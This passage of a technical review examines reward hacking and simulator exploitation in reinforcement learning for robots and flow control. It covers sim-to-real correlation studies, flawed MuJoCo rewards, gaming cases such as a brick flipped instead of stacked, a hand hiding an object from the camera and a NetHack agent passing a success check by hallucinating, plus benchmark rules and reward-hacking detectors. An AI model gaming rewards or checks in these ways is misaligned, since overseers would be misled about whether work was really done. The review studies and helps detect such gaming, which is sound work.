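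For example, suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. One specialist policy scores 1 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, another does the opposite, and a cautious policy scores 0.6 on both. The best average score across both kinds of floor is therefore 0.6. If training uses two sampled floors, half the time they are the same kind, and a specialist scores 1. Otherwise the cautious policy scores highest, with 0.6. The average training score is therefore 0.8, which is 0.2 above the best true average, so the bias is 0.2. On fresh floors, the chosen policies average only 0.55, because a specialist averages 0.5. With four sampled floors, the bias falls to 0.125.

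Nobody can compute the bias directly for a real problem, so Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap. This is how far a candidate policy $\theta^c$ falls short of the best policy over the whole range. Their estimator replaces the whole range with a sample:

$$\hat G_n(\theta^c) = \max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta) - \hat J_n(\theta^c).$$

On a fresh sample, this estimate is on average too large by exactly the bias $b$, which makes it a cautious guide.

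Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses the estimate to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate on one set of sampled simulators. It then draws several fresh sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. Each reference competes with the candidate on the reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise for both. If a reference has learned much that the candidate lacks, the candidate was fitted too closely to its own sample. From the differences in return, SPOTA computes an upper confidence limit on the average gap:

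$$\bar G^{U} = 2\bar G - Q_{\alpha}\left[\bar G^{B}\right].$$

Here $\bar G$ is the average difference and $Q_\alpha[\bar G^B]$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of averages recomputed from random resamples of the differences. Training stops once $\bar G^U$ falls below a user-chosen threshold $\beta$. Until then, SPOTA enlarges the sets of simulators and trains a new candidate. Most of the computation goes into training the references. With ten references, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only an eleventh of the simulated experience trains the policy that will run on the robot.

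Muratore and colleagues transferred the resulting policies to a real ball-balancing plate and a real pole on a cart without further training. But the confidence limit covers only simulators drawn from the same range, and it is approximate because reinforcement learning may not find the best reference policy. If every sampled simulator let robots slide along walls, the candidate and reference policies could all slide equally well. The estimated gap would then be zero, but the candidate would still fail on a robot that stops on contact.

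### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later navigation simulators predict real results well. *EmbodiedSplat* (2025), which rebuilds rooms from iPhone recordings, reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulated and real scores. Most recent studies concern robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

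*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects with a low-cost arm and with a simulated copy of it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tasks with a real arm and in three simulators, using 11,800 simulated trials. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores with real trials from other groups.

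| Study | Simulator | Real trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces*, picking up objects | MolmoSpaces-Bench | 752 | 0.96 |
| Hickok | SO-101 Bench | 225 | 0.90 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | REALM | 1,115 for all three simulators | 0.79 |
| | VLA-Arena | | 0.73 |
| | SIMPLER | | 0.40 |

Hickok's simulator ranked all five policies in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The order of the last two is uncertain, since they succeeded 8 and 7 times out of 45 on the real arm. Every policy also had a higher success rate in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Similarly, the simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) identified the better of two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons, but its success rates were off by 31 points on average.

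The averages in the table hide large differences between conditions. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. A simulator that predicts one measure well may predict another poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four settings and found a correlation of 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations, so its simulator would be little help in choosing the safest policy.

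*X2Real* (2026) correlates simulated and real scores across tasks for one policy, rather than across policies. The correlation is 0.96 on general tasks and 0.74 once precision tasks are included, one of which has a 70% success rate in reality and 0% in simulation. This shows which tasks the simulator scores inaccurately, but gives little evidence of whether it would rank two policies correctly.

### Telling exploitation from an ordinary gap

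Hickok's policies scored higher in simulation than in reality, but there is little reason to suspect exploitation. Four of the five were neural networks that learned by imitating human demonstrations, so their training never rewarded them for exploiting faults in the simulator. The fifth was a language model that wrote code and used one of the other four for grasping. Hickok attributes much of the gap on one task to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in simulation and was easily knocked out of place. One policy put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials but only 3 of 9 real ones.

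An ordinary gap between simulation and reality can also make the simulated score too low, which exploitation never does. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

Reinforcement learning in simulation carries a greater risk. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) started from policies that imitated real demonstrations with a robot hand, improved them in simulation by several methods, and ran 121 real trials per method across eight tasks.

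| Training | Simulated success (%) | Real success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| Unconstrained reinforcement learning | 61.8 | 17.8 |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| Small corrections to the imitated actions | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| SCORE, latent steering only | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| SCORE, with small corrections | 76.2 | 89.9 |

Unconstrained training raised simulated success by 60 percentage points and cut real success by 20. With the imitation policy as the reference, this meets Laidlaw and colleagues' condition for reward hacking. In a task where a hand had to push a ball into a goal, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that was possible only with the simulated contacts. It succeeded in 91% of simulated trials but in only 3 of 15 real ones. SCORE, which mostly restricts the policy to actions that the imitation policy could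 already produce, succeeded in 50% of simulated trials and 9 of 15 real ones.

The correlation alone would not have revealed this. Across the five methods that used reinforcement learning, the averages in the table have a correlation of 0.98 and the same order in simulation and reality. The methods whose policies transferred worst also happened to score lowest in simulation. Adding the imitation policy lowers the correlation to 0.44. (The simulator used a wider range of starting positions than the real trials on several tasks, which probably lowers all the simulated scores.)

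The same policy can exploit the simulator and also show an ordinary gap between simulation and reality. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to lift a can and place it beside a pot. The simulator checked only the objects' final positions, so some policies shoved the pot towards the can instead. The simulated pot also slid unrealistically far when struck. On the real robot, one method's policy shoved the pot in 5 of 25 trials and placed the can properly in 2. The policy trained with a penalty for unwanted contact never shoved the pot but placed the can properly in only 6 of 25 trials, so most of its failures must have had another cause.

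A simulator can predict ordinary behaviour accurately and still be open to exploitation. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested neural-network simulators that were accurate on held-out recordings. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes of a test with proper physics. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had not learned to predict them. Similarly, a correlation measured on one set of policies is weak evidence about a new policy optimised against the simulator.

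### What real trials cost

Kadian and colleagues ran each of nine agents 45 times in a real room. Each run took about six minutes, for a total of 40.5 hours, and a person watched throughout. The simulated runs took less than a minute altogether. With 45 real runs per agent, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 384 runs per agent, or 43 eight-hour days for all nine.

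*Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that runs a small number of trials both on the robot and in simulation, estimates the simulator's average error from them, and uses that estimate to correct a much larger number of simulated trials. This gives a valid confidence interval for real success with 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials. The correction applies only to the policies and conditions in the paired trials. If further training teaches a policy to slide along walls, the old correction will be too small, and detecting this will require new trials on the robot.

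## Robot walking and manipulation: measuring success apart from the reward

A policy can transfer perfectly from a simulator to a real robot and still do the wrong thing if the reward didn't match the intended task. A hardware trial scored with the same reward won't reveal this, so researchers need a separate measure of whether the robot did the task.

### What a standard walking reward pays for

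Hundreds of papers have trained policies on a small family of simulated robots in MuJoCo. The robots now belong to Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments. The goal in Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation for the two-legged robot, is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each step the reward is

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v_x - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{17} a_i^2 - c,$$

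where $v_x$ is the forward speed in metres per second, the $a_i$ are the torques at the 17 joints, and $c$ is a penalty for large contact forces. The 5 is a bonus for staying upright, which here means only that the centre of the torso is between 1 and 2 metres high. An episode ends when the torso leaves that range, or after 1,000 steps (15 seconds).

These weights value staying up far more than moving. The scores below leave out the two penalties.

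| Behaviour | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 15 s | 0 m | 5,000 |
| Walks at 1 m/s for 15 s | 15 m | 6,250 |
| Walks at 1 m/s and falls after 9 s | 9 m | 3,750 |
| Runs at 4 m/s and falls after 7.5 s | 30 m | 5,000 |

At 1 m/s, walking earns more reward than standing still only if the robot stays up for more than 800 of the 1,000 steps. Early in training, when most attempts to walk end in a fall, a policy can easily settle on standing still. That would be a failure to learn rather than exploitation, because reliable walking scores higher. But a score of 5,000 could come from a motionless robot or from one that ran 30 metres and fell.

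The reward also depends very little on style of movement. The environment limits each torque to 0.4, so running every motor at its limit reduces the reward by 0.27 per step, which an extra 0.22 m/s of speed would offset. The six arm motors account for less than 0.1 per step, so thrashing the arms increases the reward if it makes the robot even 0.08 m/s faster. The reward also has no term for the feet or the direction the robot faces, so running sideways earns as much as running normally at the same speed.

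The Farama Foundation's four-legged *Ant* weights its rewards and penalties very differently. The upright bonus is 1 per step, and running all eight motors at full torque incurs a penalty of 4, equal to the reward for moving at 4 m/s. The upright check measures only the torso's height, so an Ant on its back passes if its torso is at least 0.2 metres above the ground. For the one-legged Hopper, the Farama Foundation also limits the torso's tilt to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

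### Errors in the MuJoCo tasks

The weights are design choices, but earlier versions of these tasks also contained mistakes. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists several that version 5 corrects.

Some robots used to receive the upright bonus even on steps when they were no longer upright. By default, a fall ends the episode, so the error added at most one bonus per episode. That is 5 points out of several thousand for a skilled humanoid, but about a twentieth of the score for one early in training that falls after 20 steps. This may be why the Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the correction.

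The contact penalty was always zero in version 4 of Humanoid, and version 4 of Ant left it out by default. In versions 2 and 3, it depended on which release of MuJoCo the researcher had installed. Users reported in a GitHub issue, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that the forces read zero under MuJoCo 2.0. Two researchers could therefore train on the same named task with different rewards.

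The effect of the contact-force penalty depends on the robot. For Ant, version 5 clips each of 78 force readings to between −1 and 1, sums their squares and multiplies the total by 0.0005. The penalty therefore can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points in a full episode. For Humanoid the cap is 10 per step, twice the upright bonus, so a gait that pounds the ground could lose much of its score in version 5 but nothing in version 4. Researchers could still compare the two versions by distance travelled and number of falls, as long as the robot's body is the same.

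In the two-legged Walker2d, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 until version 5, which set both to 1.9.

A faulty reward can also hide success. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Under one setting, the environment moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the reward was zero even when the robot had arrived. Anyone who looked only at the reward would have concluded that the policy had learned nothing. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* date the correction to September 2023.

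### Walking without feet

Ending an episode when the robot falls saves computing time, but it also gives the agent information about what counts as walking. Dharna and colleagues include a firsthand account from Batra and colleagues, who removed this cutoff for a simulated humanoid. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. The researchers had assumed that this share could not be zero for both feet. Without the cutoff, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

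Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting a weakness in the environment. The reward never required the robot to stay on its feet. The physics need not be at fault, since a real body can also slide along on its hips.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed such cutoffs because they wanted agents to learn only from people's judgements, and a cutoff would have given the agents information about the task. They replaced the cutoffs with a penalty that the agents had to discover.

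### A brick flipped instead of stacked

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode had 150 steps and lasted 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only the finished stack didn't work because random movements almost never produce one, so they added shaping rewards for partial progress. In the final design, the arm received 0.125 per step for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. Other terms grew smoothly as the arm approached each goal.

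Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be raised 3 cm only if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip it over instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

The best-known account, by Krakovna and colleagues, suggests that the reward rose with the height of the bottom face. One of them later corrected this in a comment, saying that the arm received a fixed bonus once the bottom face was above 3 cm. Extra height would have added no reward, which explains why the arm didn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one.

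Stacking probably still earned far more reward than flipping. If the faulty version gave the same rewards as the final one, an arm that flipped the brick by step 30 would collect 0.25 for each of the remaining 120 steps, or 30 points. An arm that finished the stack by step 50 would collect 100 points. Checking which behaviour the formula rewarded most would therefore not have revealed the problem. Flipping was easier to find, and training got stuck on it.

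In another failed version, the arm grasped the brick but wouldn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can't change which policy is best if it is potential-based. This means that the designer assigns each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays only for changes in it:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

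With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards over an episode add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_T$ is the final state. If the designer also sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end, the total is the same for every policy that starts from the same state. A policy would then gain 0.25 for flipping the brick and lose it later. The wrong reference point could still slow learning, but leaving the brick upside down would not increase the total shaping reward.

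Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping. They started training episodes at random points along successful attempts by an already trained policy, so the arm was often close to finishing. The arm then learned the task within a million steps from a reward for the finished stack alone. This method removes the faulty height measurement, but it requires a demonstrator or a policy that can already do the task.

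"Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation" tested its trained policies separately, with 1,000 random starts per task. The success rate was 99.2% for grasping, 98.2% for stacking a brick already in the hand, and 95.5% for the full task. These figures are easier to interpret than total reward, which combines reliability and speed. Counting only the stacking reward, an arm that always succeeds after 50 steps earns 100 points per episode, the same average as an arm that fails 23% of the time but otherwise succeeds after 20 steps.

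A success rate still depends on how the researchers define success. A grasp counted as successful if the brick was above the table. If they had measured its height from the bottom face as well, every flipped brick would have counted as a success.

### A grasp judged from one camera

Some goals are easier to recognise than to put into a formula. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward that explains these choices. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the rewards it predicts for the two clips, the assumed probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

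$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

A clip that leads another by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. The agent trains on the predicted reward while the person keeps comparing new clips.

OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people comparing clips saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

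That remedy still relies on someone looking carefully at one picture. A second camera would be a stronger check. In a simulator, an even better check would be to raise the hand and measure whether the object rises with it, because the result doesn't depend on how the scene looks.

People watching a clip also can't judge torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques that the standard walking tasks include. A gait that looks good to people could therefore waste any amount of power, as could a wall controller whose actuation power isn't counted.

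Human feedback sometimes guides training better than a reward formula. For the Ant robot, people were told to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Their feedback worked significantly better than artificial feedback computed from the task's own reward, even though that reward included a bonus for staying upright.

### Success tests kept out of training

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human feedback and used each benchmark task's original reward only for evaluation, so they could measure success separately from the training signal. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, though each result with human feedback came from a single run.

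The hidden score also revealed a failure. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. These agents would have looked successful if judged by the learned reward alone, because it captured only part of the goal.

A success test should measure the intended result directly, from starting positions that the policy has not trained on. Hiding a measure from the agent doesn't make it correct, so the original walking reward would still be a poor measure of walking even if the agent never saw it.

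The test also loses value when designers use it to choose among rewards. Suppose they try 20 versions of a reward, each of which produces a policy that succeeds half the time, and run each policy 100 times. The best result will average about 59% by luck alone. Repeating the test on the winning policy with new starting conditions will bring the figure back to about 50%.

Testing from fresh starts doesn't help if a policy can pass the test without doing the task. If the designers of the stacking task had measured success by the height of the block's bottom face, any reward that led to flipping would have passed, and they would have kept it. More trials would only have made them more confident. Designers who choose the reward that scores best on the test are optimising against the test, just as the agent optimises against the reward. If Deng and colleagues had selected rewards by their simulator's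 check of final positions, they could easily have ended up with more policies that shoved the pot.

Researchers therefore need another test that measures something different and that they don't consult until they have finished choosing. For stacking, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick be the right way up and lined up with the brick below. A final test could also check whether the stack still stands after the arm lets go.

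### Rewards written or judged by AI models

Language models can now write and revise rewards in place of designers. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known example. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains a policy with each. The system then measures how well each policy performs the task and gives the results to the language model, which writes improved reward functions. This is a legitimate way to find a good reward, but because the success measure guides the search, the final success rate on that measure is not an independent result.

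A language model can also supply the reward by judging progress. Dharna and colleagues describe Motif, a system for NetHack in which Klissarov and colleagues trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented. But when the researchers examined its behaviour, they found that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes monsters change their appearance at random, so eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, which was enough to pass the game's success check.

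The NetHack case matters for robots, even though the game has essentially no physics, because the fault was in the success check. Earlier algorithms had not found this fault, and Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more deeply. A success test that has worked for years may therefore fail with a stronger agent, so researchers still need to look at what the policy does.

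Other systems have a vision-language model compare images of the robot with a written description of the task. This is much cheaper than paying people to watch clips. But if the model sees the scene from only one camera, a hand in front of the object could mislead the model as easily as it misled people. Showing the model several views would help. Contact forces or the object's measured position would be a better final test of the finished policy than the same model's judgment, because the model would probably repeat its own mistakes.

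### When an ugly gait is a valid solution

OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make the one-legged Hopper do a backflip. They also trained a policy to do one from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. If the task was to do a backflip, both policies succeeded, though the researchers found the backflip from the handwritten reward "a lot less elegant."

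Their formula can be decoded with the list of sensor readings in Farama Foundation's *Hopper*:

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,P + 0.05\,u).$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the height of the torso and $u$ is its backward speed. $P$ multiplies each motor's action by the speed of its joint, which makes it proportional to mechanical power. The reward therefore rises with the power the robot uses while rotating backwards. On a battery-powered robot, this could be a more serious fault than the lack of elegance.

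An odd gait breaks an unstated requirement if the designers can name something it does that they can't accept, such as draining the battery or overheating a joint. They should then turn that into a number. For energy, the usual one is the cost of transport,

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{P}{m g v},$$

where $P$ is now the power used in watts, $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $v$ is its speed. Humanoid's torque penalty is a poor substitute, because a robot that holds a crouch pays it even though its motors do no mechanical work. Once the designers have set a limit, they should apply it to every policy, including the ones that look natural. If they can't name any harm, the gait is merely ugly, and they should accept it.

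By this standard, thrashing arms are fine in a simulated race but not on a robot that has to carry a tray. Gliding on the hips fails Humanoid's stated goal, which rules out falling over, but it was a valid discovery for Batra and colleagues, who wanted as many different gaits as possible. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar search in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet, a gait that would be very useful if its feet were broken.

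The robot model can also cause an odd gait. A limping Walker2d may have been making the best use of one slippery foot and one that gripped well. The limp would then be a valid solution for the simulated robot, and correcting the friction would help more than penalising asymmetry. According to the Farama Foundation, the standard robot models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic, so a natural-looking gait in these tasks isn't good evidence that the gait would work on a real robot.

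## Benchmark protocols and automatic detectors

Hundreds of papers inherited the faults in the MuJoCo walking tasks, because researchers who adopt a benchmark also adopt its scoring rules. Good rules can spread the same way. If a benchmark requires new starting states, repeated training runs and a comparison with a hand-designed controller, every result on it undergoes those checks.

Two recent suites try to set benchmark rules for flow control. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* describes FluidGym, whose 13 environments cover cylinders, airfoils, turbulent channels and fluid heated from below. *HydroGym* (Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues, 2025) presents 42 environments across 13 geometries.

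### What earlier studies left out

The FluidGym paper criticizes many earlier studies for comparing a learned policy only with the uncontrolled flow, and notes that episodes often start from the same flow state. It also criticizes several studies for testing the policy on the starting states used in training, and some for reporting a single training run and no random seed.

The last criticism applies to two papers that report large drag reductions in turbulent channels. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* reports a best reduction of 43%, and *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* reports 37%. These figures may be typical of the methods or partly due to luck, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

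If every episode starts from the same state, a policy can learn a sequence of actions timed to that particular flow. This matters more for a turbulent channel, where no two starting states are alike, than for flow past a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100, where they differ mainly in the phase of the vortex shedding.

Outperforming the uncontrolled flow is weak evidence of success, because a simple controller may do so too. In FluidGym's convection tasks, a policy adjusts heaters under a layer of fluid to reduce the heat that the moving fluid carries upward. On the easiest two-dimensional version, the standard algorithm SAC reduced this heat transfer by 15.0%, while a simple linear controller reduced it by 16.2%.

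### New starting flows and five training runs

FluidGym supplies ten starting flows for training, ten for validation and ten for testing. Researchers can use the validation flows to choose between versions of a method and keep the test flows for the final evaluation. Each reset also perturbs the flow and advances it by a random number of steps. The published results use five training seeds per algorithm and ten test episodes per seed.

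Drag reductions averaged over whole test episodes are smaller than those at the best moments of a run. In one test episode on the easiest cylinder task, SAC's final drag was about 8% below the uncontrolled value, which matches the 2018 result of Rabault and colleagues, but SAC's average reduction over the test set was 6.7%. For the channel, the paper's validation appendix reports a 30% reduction for a learned controller, but no test-set average in its results exceeds 20.7%.

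Five seeds give only a rough estimate of how much training runs vary. If the runs' scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% confidence interval around the mean of five is about $\pm1.24s$. The paper acknowledges that five seeds are too few for firm comparisons between algorithms.

Repeated runs can also catch exploitation that occurs only sometimes. If each training run has a 20% chance of finding an exploit, five runs have a 67% chance of finding it at least once. But FluidGym's tables report the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Each seed supplies only a fifth of the 50 test episodes, so the reported mean could leave out a run that behaved completely differently from the others. To rule this out, readers need the results for individual seeds, which FluidGym provides along with the trained models.

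### Actuation power in the two suites

None of FluidGym's drag rewards penalizes actuation power. The reward is the fractional reduction in wall friction for the channel, the usual drag reduction minus a lift penalty for the cylinder, and the increase in lift-to-drag ratio for the airfoil. The results tables also omit power. They list the reward, the drag reduction or its equivalent, and, for the cylinder, the average lift.

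FluidGym limits the actuation velocity in the channel to the friction velocity $u_\tau$, the same limit as for the controllers of Tonti and Vinuesa. The best test-set drag reduction at $Re_\tau = 180$, 20.7%, saves about 3.2 wall units of power. A controller that always ran at its limit would use all the power it saved if the pressure opposing it averaged 3.2 times the wall friction, which is well within the range of pressures in such a channel. The FluidGym controllers may use far less power than this, but we can't tell from their scores.

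The omission would be easy to fix. The simulator already calculates the pressure at the wall, so anyone could rerun the published models and apply the energy account without further training.

HydroGym's rewards are configurable and typically target lower drag, steadier flow or better mixing. The formulas are in a supplement, and the main article reports drag results without actuator power, so users have to check the formula for each task. The article gives no energy figures, but it does note that one training method produced smaller actions than another in a mixing task.

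This matters most for HydroGym's largest drag reductions. Lagemann and colleagues report reductions of about 90% in two dimensions and more than 93% in three for the fluidic pinball, three cylinders that can each rotate. The rear two turn in opposite directions and drive a jet of fluid into the wake. The jet produces thrust, which with enough power could cancel the drag completely or even propel the cylinders upstream.

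A rough calculation gives the speed at which the saving would disappear. Two long cylinders turning steadily in still fluid with surface speed $V$ use a power of $8\pi\mu V^2$ per metre. This equals the power saved by a 90% drag reduction when

$$\left(\frac{V}{U}\right)^2 = \frac{0.9\,C_D\,Re}{16\pi}.$$

If the group's uncontrolled drag coefficient were 3, the break-even surface speed at $Re = 100$ would be about 2.3 times the stream speed. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the passing stream changes the friction. Lagemann and colleagues don't give the rotation speeds in the main article, so the 90% could be a large net saving or a net loss.

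### Recovering the lift from the score

FluidGym's cylinder reward does guard against a wake that leans to one side, by penalizing lift. The penalty has a weight of 1, so subtracting the reward from the drop in the drag coefficient gives the average magnitude of the lift coefficient, shown for four results in the last column below. These values are approximate because the paper averages each quantity separately. DPC, in the second row, trains the policy by differentiating through the simulator, and PPO is another standard algorithm.

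| Jet-control task and algorithm | Drag reduction (%) | Reward | Average lift, with sign | Average size of lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, $Re = 500$, SAC | 44.4 | 1.352 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 2D, $Re = 500$, DPC | 26.7 | −0.336 | 0.524 | 1.30 |
| 3D, $Re = 250$, PPO | 7.2 | −0.211 | −0.194 | 0.43 |
| 3D, $Re = 250$, SAC | 6.3 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.18 |

DPC reduces drag by 26.7% but earns a low reward because it produces a large lift, part of which is a steady sideways force. Its result would look respectable in a table that showed only drag. In the three-dimensional task, PPO reduces drag more than SAC but earns a lower reward, again because of lift.

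The signed average lift is a weaker check because it combines results from five separately trained policies, whose lifts cancel if some bend the wake upward and others downward. The magnitude of the lift can't cancel this way. For SAC at $Re = 500$, it gives an upper bound of about 0.26 on any steady lift in a typical run.

A policy can earn a negative reward and still do better than no control. The reward would also penalize the uncontrolled wake for its oscillating lift. In the hardest two-dimensional convection task, the linear controller scores −0.38 even though it reduces heat transfer by 2.9%. The score is negative because the reward uses a reference value of about 7.24, while the uncontrolled flows in the results table average 7.85.

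The cylinder results also strengthen the earlier doubts about two-dimensional wakes. At $Re = 500$, SAC reduced drag by 44.4% in two dimensions, but the best agent trained directly in three dimensions reduced it by only 2.4%. Part of the gap may be a failure to learn, because policies transferred from two dimensions did better than those trained in three. The physics also differs, since the three-dimensional cylinder without control already has 29% less drag than the two-dimensional one.

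### What a good score rules out

| Possible exploitation or error | Does a good FluidGym score rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Actions memorised for one starting flow | Yes, because the test flows are new |
| One lucky training run | Mostly, because the score combines five |
| A large steady lift on the cylinder | Yes, if the reader compares reward with drag saving |
| Wasteful actuation | No |
| Control fitted to a small channel | Only if the policy also works unchanged in the large one |
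| Errors in the flow solver | No |

FluidGym includes the larger channel needed for the fifth row. In that channel, policies trained in the small channel performed about as well as opposition control and much better than policies trained in the large channel from the start. This is good evidence that the policies didn't depend on the channel's size, but it provides no evidence about wall power, since a controller can waste as much power in one channel as in the other.

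To check for solver errors, Lagemann and colleagues validated HydroGym's flows against published results. This tests only flows that other researchers have already measured or computed. A trained policy can push the fluid into states that none of those flows contain, much as Sims's creatures twitched faster than his integration method could handle. The claim that validation "ensures" learned strategies reflect real physics and not numerical artifacts is therefore too strong. Later in the same article, Lagemann and colleagues more accurately list methods for confirming that policies don't exploit artifacts as future work.

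HydroGym could support a better test because it has three separate flow solvers behind a common interface. Wherever two of them cover the same flow, a researcher could train a policy in one and run it unchanged in the other. Lagemann and colleagues produced their main training results with a single solver, and their transfer experiments change the Reynolds number, the body shape or the number of dimensions rather than the solver. Policies that continued training under the new conditions needed about half as many episodes as policies trained from scratch, but results without further training were modest. Only the results without further training test the original policy, because additional training can replace an exploit with a sound strategy.

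Lagemann and colleagues also say that researchers must compare learned policies with classical controllers. Their main article compares reinforcement-learning algorithms with one another and with the uncontrolled flow, so FluidGym's criticism of earlier studies also applies to HydroGym. FluidGym provides hand-designed controllers for the channel and convection tasks but not for the cylinder or airfoil.

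### Six detectors and 15,247 episodes

Benchmark rules apply before anyone knows what a policy will do, while a detector checks a particular policy's behaviour for signs of exploitation. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested a combination of six detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments: five Atari video games, four MuJoCo robots, three grid mazes and three tasks built to provoke exploitation.

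The July 2025 version of the paper reports a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged episodes that involve exploitation) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of exploiting episodes that the detectors flag). The January 2026 revision, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, extends the subject to language models.

Shihab and colleagues calculated precision and recall from only the 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 15,247 episodes would suggest. They counted each of the other 13,091 as exploitation if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and use those episodes only to explore patterns.

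The episodes can't be complete training runs either. Five algorithms in 15 environments with ten seeds each would make 750 runs, with only about 20 episodes per run, yet Shihab and colleagues report that exploitation usually appears between episodes 200 and 800. The data must therefore be a sample, and they don't explain how they chose it. A sample that favoured suspicious episodes would inflate the reported frequency of exploitation, which was 21.3% of the expert-labelled episodes.

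The next table shows what triggers each of the six detectors and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that the other five achieve without it. All six together achieve an F1 score of 0.800.

| What triggers the detector | Uses the true objective? | F1 score without it |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual ratio of proxy reward to true reward | yes | 0.758 |
| A fall in the correlation between the two | yes | 0.759 |
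| Unusual sequences of actions | no | 0.787 |
| Scores far outside the normal range | no | 0.789 |
| Odd statistics in the reward signal | no | 0.792 |
| Unauthorised changes to the reward calculation | no | 0.796 |

The fourth detector is meant to catch exploitation of a simulator fault. It would also flag a valid strategy that is much better than its predecessors, and it would miss an exploit with a believable score, such as a wall controller that wastes power but has a reported drag reduction of 30%.

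The reported accuracy for simulator faults is based on few examples. The experts found exploitation in about 459 episodes, and roughly 90% of these were in categories covered by the first three detectors. That leaves about 47 episodes for simulator faults and both kinds of interference with the reward. Even if all 47 were simulator faults, the reported recall of 79.8% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

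### How the physical tasks fared

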